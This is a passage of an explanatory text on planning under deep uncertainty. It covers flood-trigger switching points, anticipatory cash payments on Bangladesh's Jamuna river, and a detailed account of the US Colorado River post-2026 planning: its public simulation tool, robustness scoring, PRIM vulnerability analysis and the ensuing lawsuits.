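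Suppose the town below the imaginary dam currently relies on early releases. The signpost is the largest river flow of the past ten years, which is now 880 cubic metres a second and is rising by 10 a year.

| Action | Protects the town up to | Years to put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Early releases (in use) | 1,000 | – |
| Pay farmers to let fields flood | 1,200 | 4 |
| Build a higher levee | 1,500 | 8 |

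People have to start the next action before the current one fails, so

switching point = limit of the current action − yearly rise × years needed

The valley must start the levee when the flow reaches 920, but can wait until 960 to make a deal with the farmers. If the council lets 920 pass without a decision, the levee will come too late, and the farmers' fields will be the only protection that can be ready in time. The farmers would then bear the burden because the council delayed, though nobody voted for that. Both switching points also depend on how fast the flow is forecast to rise. If it rises by 20 a year instead, the switching point for the levee is 840, which the river has already passed.

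### Reopening the discussion or acting at once

Reaching a signpost can lead to a meeting or start the action automatically. A meeting makes sense at 920 cubic metres a second, because the levee will stand for decades and people's views of the town and the farms may have changed since they drew the map. The flow would rise by only 10 cubic metres a second during a year of argument, so the planners can allow for the delay by setting the signpost at 910.

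On the Jamuna, WFP needed three days from the trigger to make the first payment, and the river peaked at the gauge on 16 July, five days after the trigger. If a committee had deliberated for three days, the first payments would have gone out on 17 July, after the peak. Acting at once was also easier to justify because a mistaken payment would have cost the fund money but hurt nobody directly.

Opening the dam's gates on a forecast is a harder case because it is urgent but can deprive farmers of their summer water. An automatic rule for opening them needs the farmers' agreement beforehand, and probably compensation for false alarms. People can ignore a signpost that only triggers a meeting, as they ignored the warnings about Somalia, so it needs a date for the decision and a default action if nobody decides.

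### When the agreed threshold is wrong

The case for triggers depends on the right people having agreed to them, which was only partly true in Bangladesh. Scott found that the government wanted help for small and medium floods across the country and preferred evacuations to cash, while the UN trigger covered large floods in selected districts. Most of the people she interviewed described "informing" government departments about the pilot rather than designing it with them. Specialists had consulted some villagers about when a flood becomes unbearable, which is better than not consulting them but far from a public decision.

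Even a threshold that everyone accepted can stop matching the flood frequency it was chosen for. The Jamuna passed the activation line in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, although the designers had aimed at a flood that comes once in ten years. When calculated only from records since 1991, the one-in-ten-year level is 20 centimetres higher, perhaps because of climate change or silt in the channel. If the agencies keep the old line, they will pay out more often and may run out of money. If they raise it, families will stand in deeper water before anyone helps them. The original agreement doesn't settle which to choose, because it assumed that the one-in-ten-year level was also the level at which water covers the floors of houses.

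Contesting a threshold is also difficult for the people it affects. According to UN Bangladesh, the country had 26 active frameworks by 2026, covering hazards from cyclones to cold waves. A resident whose home flooded for 39 hours would have to find out which framework applied and then who could change the 72-hour rule.

### Expiry dates, stop rules and overrides

An expiry date, like the one in the Colorado River's two-year operating guidelines, forces somebody to look at the threshold again, but they can still renew the rule without rethinking it. The Red Crescent's flood protocol dates from July 2021 and originally ran until October 2024. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Operations Update#1* (2026) records a request to extend it to 31 October 2026 with its actions unchanged, because work on a version covering a second river basin was unfinished. The request was sensible, since a lapse would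 have left villages uncovered during the monsoon. An expiry rule therefore has to state what happens if the review is late. One option is to allow a single extension, and only after the agency publishes how often the trigger has fired, missed and given false alarms.

A stop rule lets someone halt action on the current forecast even after it meets the threshold. In the Bangladesh pilot, the UN's most senior official in the country could pause the payments, but if the official did nothing, the money went out. Most of Scott's interviewees thought this power was necessary, partly because of near misses in 2021 and 2022, and only one argued strongly for a purely automatic trigger. Scott warns that discretion could let politics influence the decision and make the system look unreliable. She recommends written rules on who may intervene, what information they may act on, and whom they must consult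 first.

Some agencies wanted a wider power to pay when the threshold has not been met, or to move the money to another district. This would have helped in the north-east in 2022. It would also let every agency and ministry lobby for its own emergency, and the fund could be empty when a large flood came. A flood programme in South Sudan, described in allAfrica's *United Kingdom Funding Helps Protect South Sudan From Anticipated Climate Shocks*, takes a more limited approach. It uses agreed triggers where they exist and expert analysis where they don't.

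Any override can bring back the delay that the trigger was meant to remove. In the earlier example, relief costing $1 million avoids $4 million of loss, so a 40 per cent chance of flooding is well above the 25 per cent needed to justify it. If officials spend several days reviewing the forecast and the relief then avoids only $2 million of loss, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and the same forecast no longer justifies paying because of the delay.

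Any power to stop the payment should therefore have to be used within hours, and the money should be sent unless somebody signs a written reason to hold it. The reason should concern facts that the forecast could not include, such as a broken gauge or fighting in the district. An official who thinks the threshold gives too much or too little weight to cattle can raise that at the review after the flood season, when the villagers can answer.

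## The Colorado River plan, 2023 to 2026

Rules with triggers agreed in advance began governing the Colorado River in 2007, but its reservoir levels kept falling. The US government spent more than three years planning a replacement before the rules expired at the end of 2026. It used a large ensemble of futures, a robustness rule, and a public website where anyone could test a plan. The planning ended with a federal decision in August 2026, and Nevada sued three days later.

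### More promises than water

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. Its basin includes 30 federally recognised tribes. Water managers measure the river in acre-feet, each enough to cover an acre of land one foot deep. In 1922 the Colorado River Compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). Those shares assumed an average annual inflow of 18 million acre-feet, according to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River's next 10 years*. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million.

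Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, stores water leaving the Upper Basin. Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam, supplies the Lower Basin. Together they can hold 50 million acre-feet, but in August 2026 they held 12.5 million, the lowest total since before Powell began to fill in 1963. The Interior Department's *Record of Decision* (2026) states that when Powell is below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate power, and water can leave only through outlet works that may not be reliable as the sole exit for long periods. Planners therefore watch 3,500 feet, which leaves a margin of ten feet.

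The 2007 rules tied cuts to the level of Lake Mead. According to *The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool* (Smith and Bonham, 2025), the Lower Basin gave up about 333,000 acre-feet when Mead fell below 1,075 feet, and 500,000 when it fell below 1,025. California gave up nothing at any step. A drought plan in 2019 and several emergency measures followed, but storage kept falling.

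### A website for testing plans

In November 2023 the Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that runs the two dams, launched a planning tool that anyone with a web browser could use. It works like this:

1. The user picks a rule for Lake Powell's yearly releases and another for deliveries to the Lower Basin. The first version offered six release rules and eight delivery rules, or 48 combinations.
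2. The user fills in the numbers, such as the lake levels at which cuts begin and the size of each cut.
3. The bureau's own river model simulates the strategy for 30 years in 8,400 futures, which combine 400 sequences of river flow, seven levels of Upper Basin demand and three starting levels for the reservoirs.
4. The user sets goals and sees how often the strategy meets them, and in what conditions it fails.

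The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 6* (2023) gives an example of how a user might define failure. A strategy fails if, in the first 20 years, Lake Powell is below 3,525 feet in more than 20 per cent of months or Lake Mead is below 1,050 feet in more than 20 per cent of months. A user who cares about hydropower or fish could define failure differently, choosing from over 100 measures.

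The bureau preloaded about 200 example strategies, taken from about 250,000 that a search program had simulated, and warned users that the examples did not represent its own views. The examples also protected users' privacy. Strategies carried no names, and Smith and Bonham write that the preloaded ones gave "cover" to anonymous runs. A state's negotiator could therefore test a concession without revealing any interest in it.

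By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies of their own. That is respectable for such a technical website, but because users are anonymous, the numbers don't show how many were negotiators, farmers, tribal staff or students, or how many visited only once.

The tool also had two limits that mattered later. It treated a Lower Basin cut as one total, without dividing it among states or water users. It also let users change Lower Basin deliveries but treated Upper Basin water use as an uncertainty, like rainfall. Users could see how a strategy performed if Upper Basin demand grew, but they could not include an Upper Basin cut in the strategy. The bureau had a legal reason for this. It manages deliveries from Lake Mead but has no comparable power to impose cuts upstream, as Colorado Politics' *Nevada sues Trump administration over Colorado River cuts* (2026)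 points out. The states, however, were arguing about whether the Upper Basin should accept cuts.

### Which plans reached the comparison

The two groups of states submitted separate proposals in March 2024 and revised them the following winter. In its chapter on alternatives, the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) reports that it modelled both and concluded that neither was an appropriate basis for operating the two lakes together. This was agenda control, though the bureau had a technical reason for it and kept working with the states. In the summer of 2025 all seven states considered a new idea of releasing water from Lake Powell equal to a fixed percentage of the river's recent natural flow.

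The bureau published a draft environmental analysis in January 2026. It compared five alternatives without choosing a preferred one, so that the states could still reach an agreement. The figures below come from the final version and are in million acre-feet a year. The cuts include assumed reductions for Mexico.

| Alternative | Origin | Release from Lake Powell | Largest Lower Basin cut |
|---|---|---|---|
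| No Action | Required by law | Usually 8.23 | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | Designed to need no new agreements | Usually 8.23, at least 7.0 | 1.48 |
| Enhanced Coordination | Ideas from tribes, federal agencies and others | Depends on both lakes, recent flow and deliveries | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | Conservation groups' proposal | 5.0 to 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Supply Driven | Talks with the states in 2025 | 65% of the average flow over three years | 2.1 |

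Under Supply Driven, three years of flow at the record-drought average of 11.8 million acre-feet would lead to a release of about 7.7 million. The release would reach 8.23 million only if flow averaged nearly 12.7 million.

### Twelve hundred futures without probabilities

For the draft, the bureau combined 400 flow sequences with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which makes 1,200 futures for each alternative. The simulations cover 2027 to 2060. Other models then used the results to estimate effects on electricity, water temperature, dust and invasive smallmouth bass, among other things.

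The draft's appendix on decision making under deep uncertainty, *DMDU Overview and Approach* (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026), explains why the bureau assigned no probabilities. The bureau's earlier studies had reported risk as the percentage of simulations in which something went wrong, but that percentage depends heavily on which river flows are simulated.

The website's 400 flow sequences included 33 based on flows from 1988 to 2020 and 50 based on a severe drought in the sixteenth century. The bureau picked those 50, and another 153 based partly on climate models, to fill gaps in the range of conditions. Because about half of the sequences were picked for this reason, the share of futures in which a plan succeeds is not its chance of success.

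The bureau instead ranked the alternatives by satisficing scores (the share of futures in which an alternative meets a goal). It chose this rule because experts could set a suitable goal for each subject and a clear division between success and failure helps analysts look for causes. The draft contains more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability, covering 17 resources such as water deliveries, fish and air quality.

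### Finding the drought that breaks a plan

A vulnerability analysis is a search for the conditions in which a plan fails. The bureau used the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, an algorithm that searches a large set of results for simple boundaries between success and failure. PRIM usually starts with all the cases and repeatedly trims a slice from the edge, keeping the group with the highest share of the target outcome. It is called "patient" because each slice is thin.

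The bureau kept the boundaries easy to read by using one flow statistic at a time. It had 15 candidates, such as the driest single year, the driest ten-year average and the wettest five-year average. For each alternative and statistic, the program looked for a cutoff at which about 90 per cent of the futures on the safe side met the goal. The bureau then chose the statistic that best predicted failure, on average, across the alternatives.

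Suppose the goal is to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, and the statistic is the average flow in the driest ten years. With invented numbers, the search might look like this:

| Cutoff (million acre-feet a year) | Futures at or above the cutoff | Of these, futures that meet the goal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0 | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| 11.9 | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 13.0 | 200 | 196 | 98% |

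The program would choose 11.9 million acre-feet a year, which was the cutoff for the Supply Driven alternative in the real analysis. Under that alternative, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if any ten-year drought averages less than the cutoff. The worst decade on record averaged 11.8 million, so the bureau concluded that the alternative would probably fail unless the future is wetter than the recent past.

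This is much more useful than a percentage of simulations because negotiators who disagree about climate change can each compare 11.9 million with the drought they expect, without accepting the other's forecast. Officials can also compare the figure with measured flows as the years pass, as they would with a signpost on a map of pathways.

A cutoff also makes the ranking less sensitive to the mix of futures. If one alternative meets the goal whenever the driest decade averages at least 11.0 million acre-feet, and another needs 11.9 million, the first succeeds in every future where the second does, so it scores at least as high however many dry futures the analysts include. The ranking could still change with the mix if one alternative fails in short, severe droughts and the other in long, mild ones.

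But 11.9 and 11.8 differ by less than 1 per cent, and the cutoff depends on the 90 per cent standard. A somewhat lower standard might have put the record drought above the cutoff. The standard also applies only to predictions of success. In the invented example, if 130 of the 700 futures below the cutoff also meet the goal, a prediction of failure is right only 81 per cent of the time. The bureau looked for the statistic that best predicts failure but set no minimum accuracy for those predictions, which include the warning about Supply Driven.

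### Who decided what counted as failure

Every goal in the draft has four parts: a quantity to measure, a threshold, a preferred direction, and how often the plan must meet the threshold. For Lake Powell, the goal was to keep the monthly level above 3,500 feet in 100 per cent of months. An alternative therefore fails in any future where Powell drops below 3,500 feet in just one of the 408 months from January 2027 to December 2060, just as it would if the lake stayed below that level for ten years.

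That strictness makes sense for a dam that could be damaged, but less for a marina or a farm, which might survive one bad month but not ten bad years. The example from the training session is far more lenient, since it would allow Powell to be below its threshold in up to 48 of the first 240 months. Each frequency depends on how much harm people will accept, so the hydrology alone can't determine it.

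The bureau set the goals for water deliveries and reservoir levels itself. For many other subjects, it held three to six meetings per resource with outside experts, starting in May 2024. It names federal agencies and consulting firms as participants. States and tribes could contribute in other ways, including technical workgroups, consultations and comments on the draft, but contributing in these ways is different from being present when people choose a threshold.

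The draft drew 18,127 submissions, most of them form letters, and 785 unique ones, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. Nevada has sued, arguing that the bureau considered farming and river recreation but not how deep cuts would affect southern Nevada's $180 billion economy, which the state had raised in its comments, according to KUNC's *Nevada sues federal government over Lower Basin water cuts* (2026). The Interior Department says in its decision that it added analysis of social and economic effects after the comment period. The court may have to decide whether the added analysis is enough.

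The Colorado River Indian Tribes supported the final proposal's protection of water rights by seniority, rather than equal percentage cuts for everyone. But Wallace reports in the trade newspaper WLJ that their chairwoman, Amelia Flores, also asked for more meaningful consultation between governments. A community with junior rights could reasonably prefer equal percentage cuts, so there is no single tribal position for a tool to represent.

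The study also left out people upstream of Lake Powell. It started at the lake because earlier federal decisions already covered the reservoirs above it. The government has been releasing water from one of these, Flaming Gorge, to keep up Lake Powell's level, and had released about 458,000 acre-feet by the end of October 2026. Those releases would count as a success in a score for Lake Powell, but the owner of a marina at Flaming Gorge told Cowboy State Daily's *AG* (2026) that the falling water had essentially destroyed the business.

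### No agreement, and a decision with wide limits

The states spent years in closed-door meetings without reaching an agreement and changed their positions very little, according to KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026). The Lower Basin offered cuts and wanted the Upper Basin to make some too. The Upper Basin answered that its users already go short when little snow falls, and that it still has to send a fixed amount of water downstream. The states missed a federal deadline in February 2026, during the winter with the lowest snowpack on record.

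Simulating 1,200 futures could not give the basin an agreed way to balance competing priorities. The bureau had told its technical workgroup in 2023 that the basin lacked one, and that forecasts were only part of the problem.

In the spring of 2026 the bureau developed a sixth alternative and chose it as its preferred one. The final analysis, which again used 400 flow sequences, came out on 31 July, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum approved the preferred alternative on 21 August. The plan sets limits for ten years and leaves the operating rules to guidelines that the department expects to issue every two years. Powell's yearly release can range from 5.0 to 12.0 million acre-feet. Mandatory cuts in the Lower Basin can reach 3.0 million acre-feet, or 40 per cent of its normal supply, while the Upper Basin's contributions are voluntary and are capped at 200,000 acre-feet.

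The first guidelines, for 2027 and 2028, came out the same day. They are meant to keep Powell at 3,510 feet or higher and cut Lower Basin use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, two and a half times the largest cut in the 2007 rules. A federal pool of water will offset up to a quarter of the reductions for Lower Basin tribes, according to the National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*.

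### Lawsuits and a gap in California

Nevada sued over the plan on 24 August. Its immediate loss is 50,000 acre-feet from a share of 300,000, which still leaves the state more water than it uses. It objects mainly to the ten-year limits, under which it could lose about 71 per cent of its share. Its lead negotiator, John Entsminger, told Riquelmy (*Nevada files suit over Colorado River plan*) that the Lower Basin states had agreed to two years of reductions, and that ten years of forced cuts "wasn't the agreement that we shook hands on."

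Arizona and the Central Arizona Project, which carries river water to Phoenix and Tucson, asked to join the case in October. The government's response is due by 10 December. The Upper Basin states had not decided by early November whether to take part, and a lawyer for Wyoming argued that only the US Supreme Court can settle questions about the 1922 compact. The United States and Mexico reached a new agreement in September that gives Mexico less water, as Hager reports in *U.S. and Mexico sign new deal for sharing Colorado River water* (2026).

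The Lower Basin states are trying to finish their own deal on sharing the 1.25 million acre-feet, because the federal default would fall much harder on Arizona. The table compares their proposal with a split proportional to each state's normal share.

| State | Normal share (acre-feet) | Cut under the states' proposal | Cut in proportion to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 467,000 |
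| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 733,000 |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Both divisions leave the same amount of water in Lake Mead, so a robustness score based on the lake's level would be the same for both. But the choice between them moves 293,000 acre-feet a year from one state to another. The draft analysis modeled different ways of sharing cuts, including by seniority and in proportion, but users of the public website could not do so.

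Even when the states agree on a figure for each state, each one still has to decide who within it gives up water. In KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026), a manager at the Metropolitan Water District, which supplies 19 million people in Southern California, says he had expected farm districts to provide half of the 440,000 acre-feet that California would save. They turned down Metropolitan's offer of payment. He thinks the state's river board got ahead of the agencies that would have to save the water.

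By 2 December the three states had sent the federal government a draft that still included California's full amount. But the Imperial Irrigation District, the river's largest user, which has strong legal rights to the water, was not part of the deal, KJZZ reports in *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026). Metropolitan may have to cover most or all of the cut, and its board had not approved a plan to do so. Arizona's legislature also has to approve the agreement, which would start on 1 January 2027.

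### What the tool changed

Fairly good evidence suggests that the website informed the options. The bureau says it played a major role in the cuts and releases of Maximum Operational Flexibility, which grew out of the conservation groups' proposal. The National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service also used it, with the bureau, to define the goals behind Powell's releases in Enhanced Coordination. Smith and Bonham also report that the two agencies and non-governmental groups used the tool for their formal input. These accounts come from people who helped build or run the tool, but they are specific. Two of the five alternatives in the draft would probably have looked different without it.

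None of those users was a state. The tool seems to have helped most with organisations that had ideas about the river but little power over its water. A conservation group could put a fully simulated plan beside the government's own, but the tool gave the group no say over whether Arizona or California would accept the plan.

The evidence that the tool shaped the final choice is much weaker. The department chose an alternative created after the draft came out. Its stated reasons are the drought, the record-low reservoirs, the old rules' failure to reduce risk, and the lack of agreement between the states. They do not include a robustness score, and the department mentions the deep-uncertainty method only briefly, as the way the bureau analysed environmental effects. The case for influence would be stronger if there were a record of officials rejecting or changing an option because of how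 it performed across the futures.

The department defended its late addition partly by arguing that the addition's environmental effects were well within the range of the draft alternatives. Maximum Operational Flexibility had widened that range, with releases as low as 5.0 million acre-feet and cuts of up to 4.0 million. By helping to design that alternative, the tool's users may have indirectly made it easier for the department to justify its own wide limits, which the conservation groups did not necessarily want.

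The simulations may also have encouraged the department to avoid a fixed long-term plan. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs. Rules that change every two years are a sensible response to that finding. But officials had just watched both lakes fall to record lows and had no agreement from the states, so they might well have chosen short-term rules without the simulations.

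The department plans to review the first guidelines in October 2027 and wants any agreed recommendations for the next set by 1 May 2028. Before then, the bureau could let users of the website propose Upper Basin cuts and divide Lower Basin cuts among states and water districts. These settings would be politically awkward, but would let people test the choices the states are now disputing.
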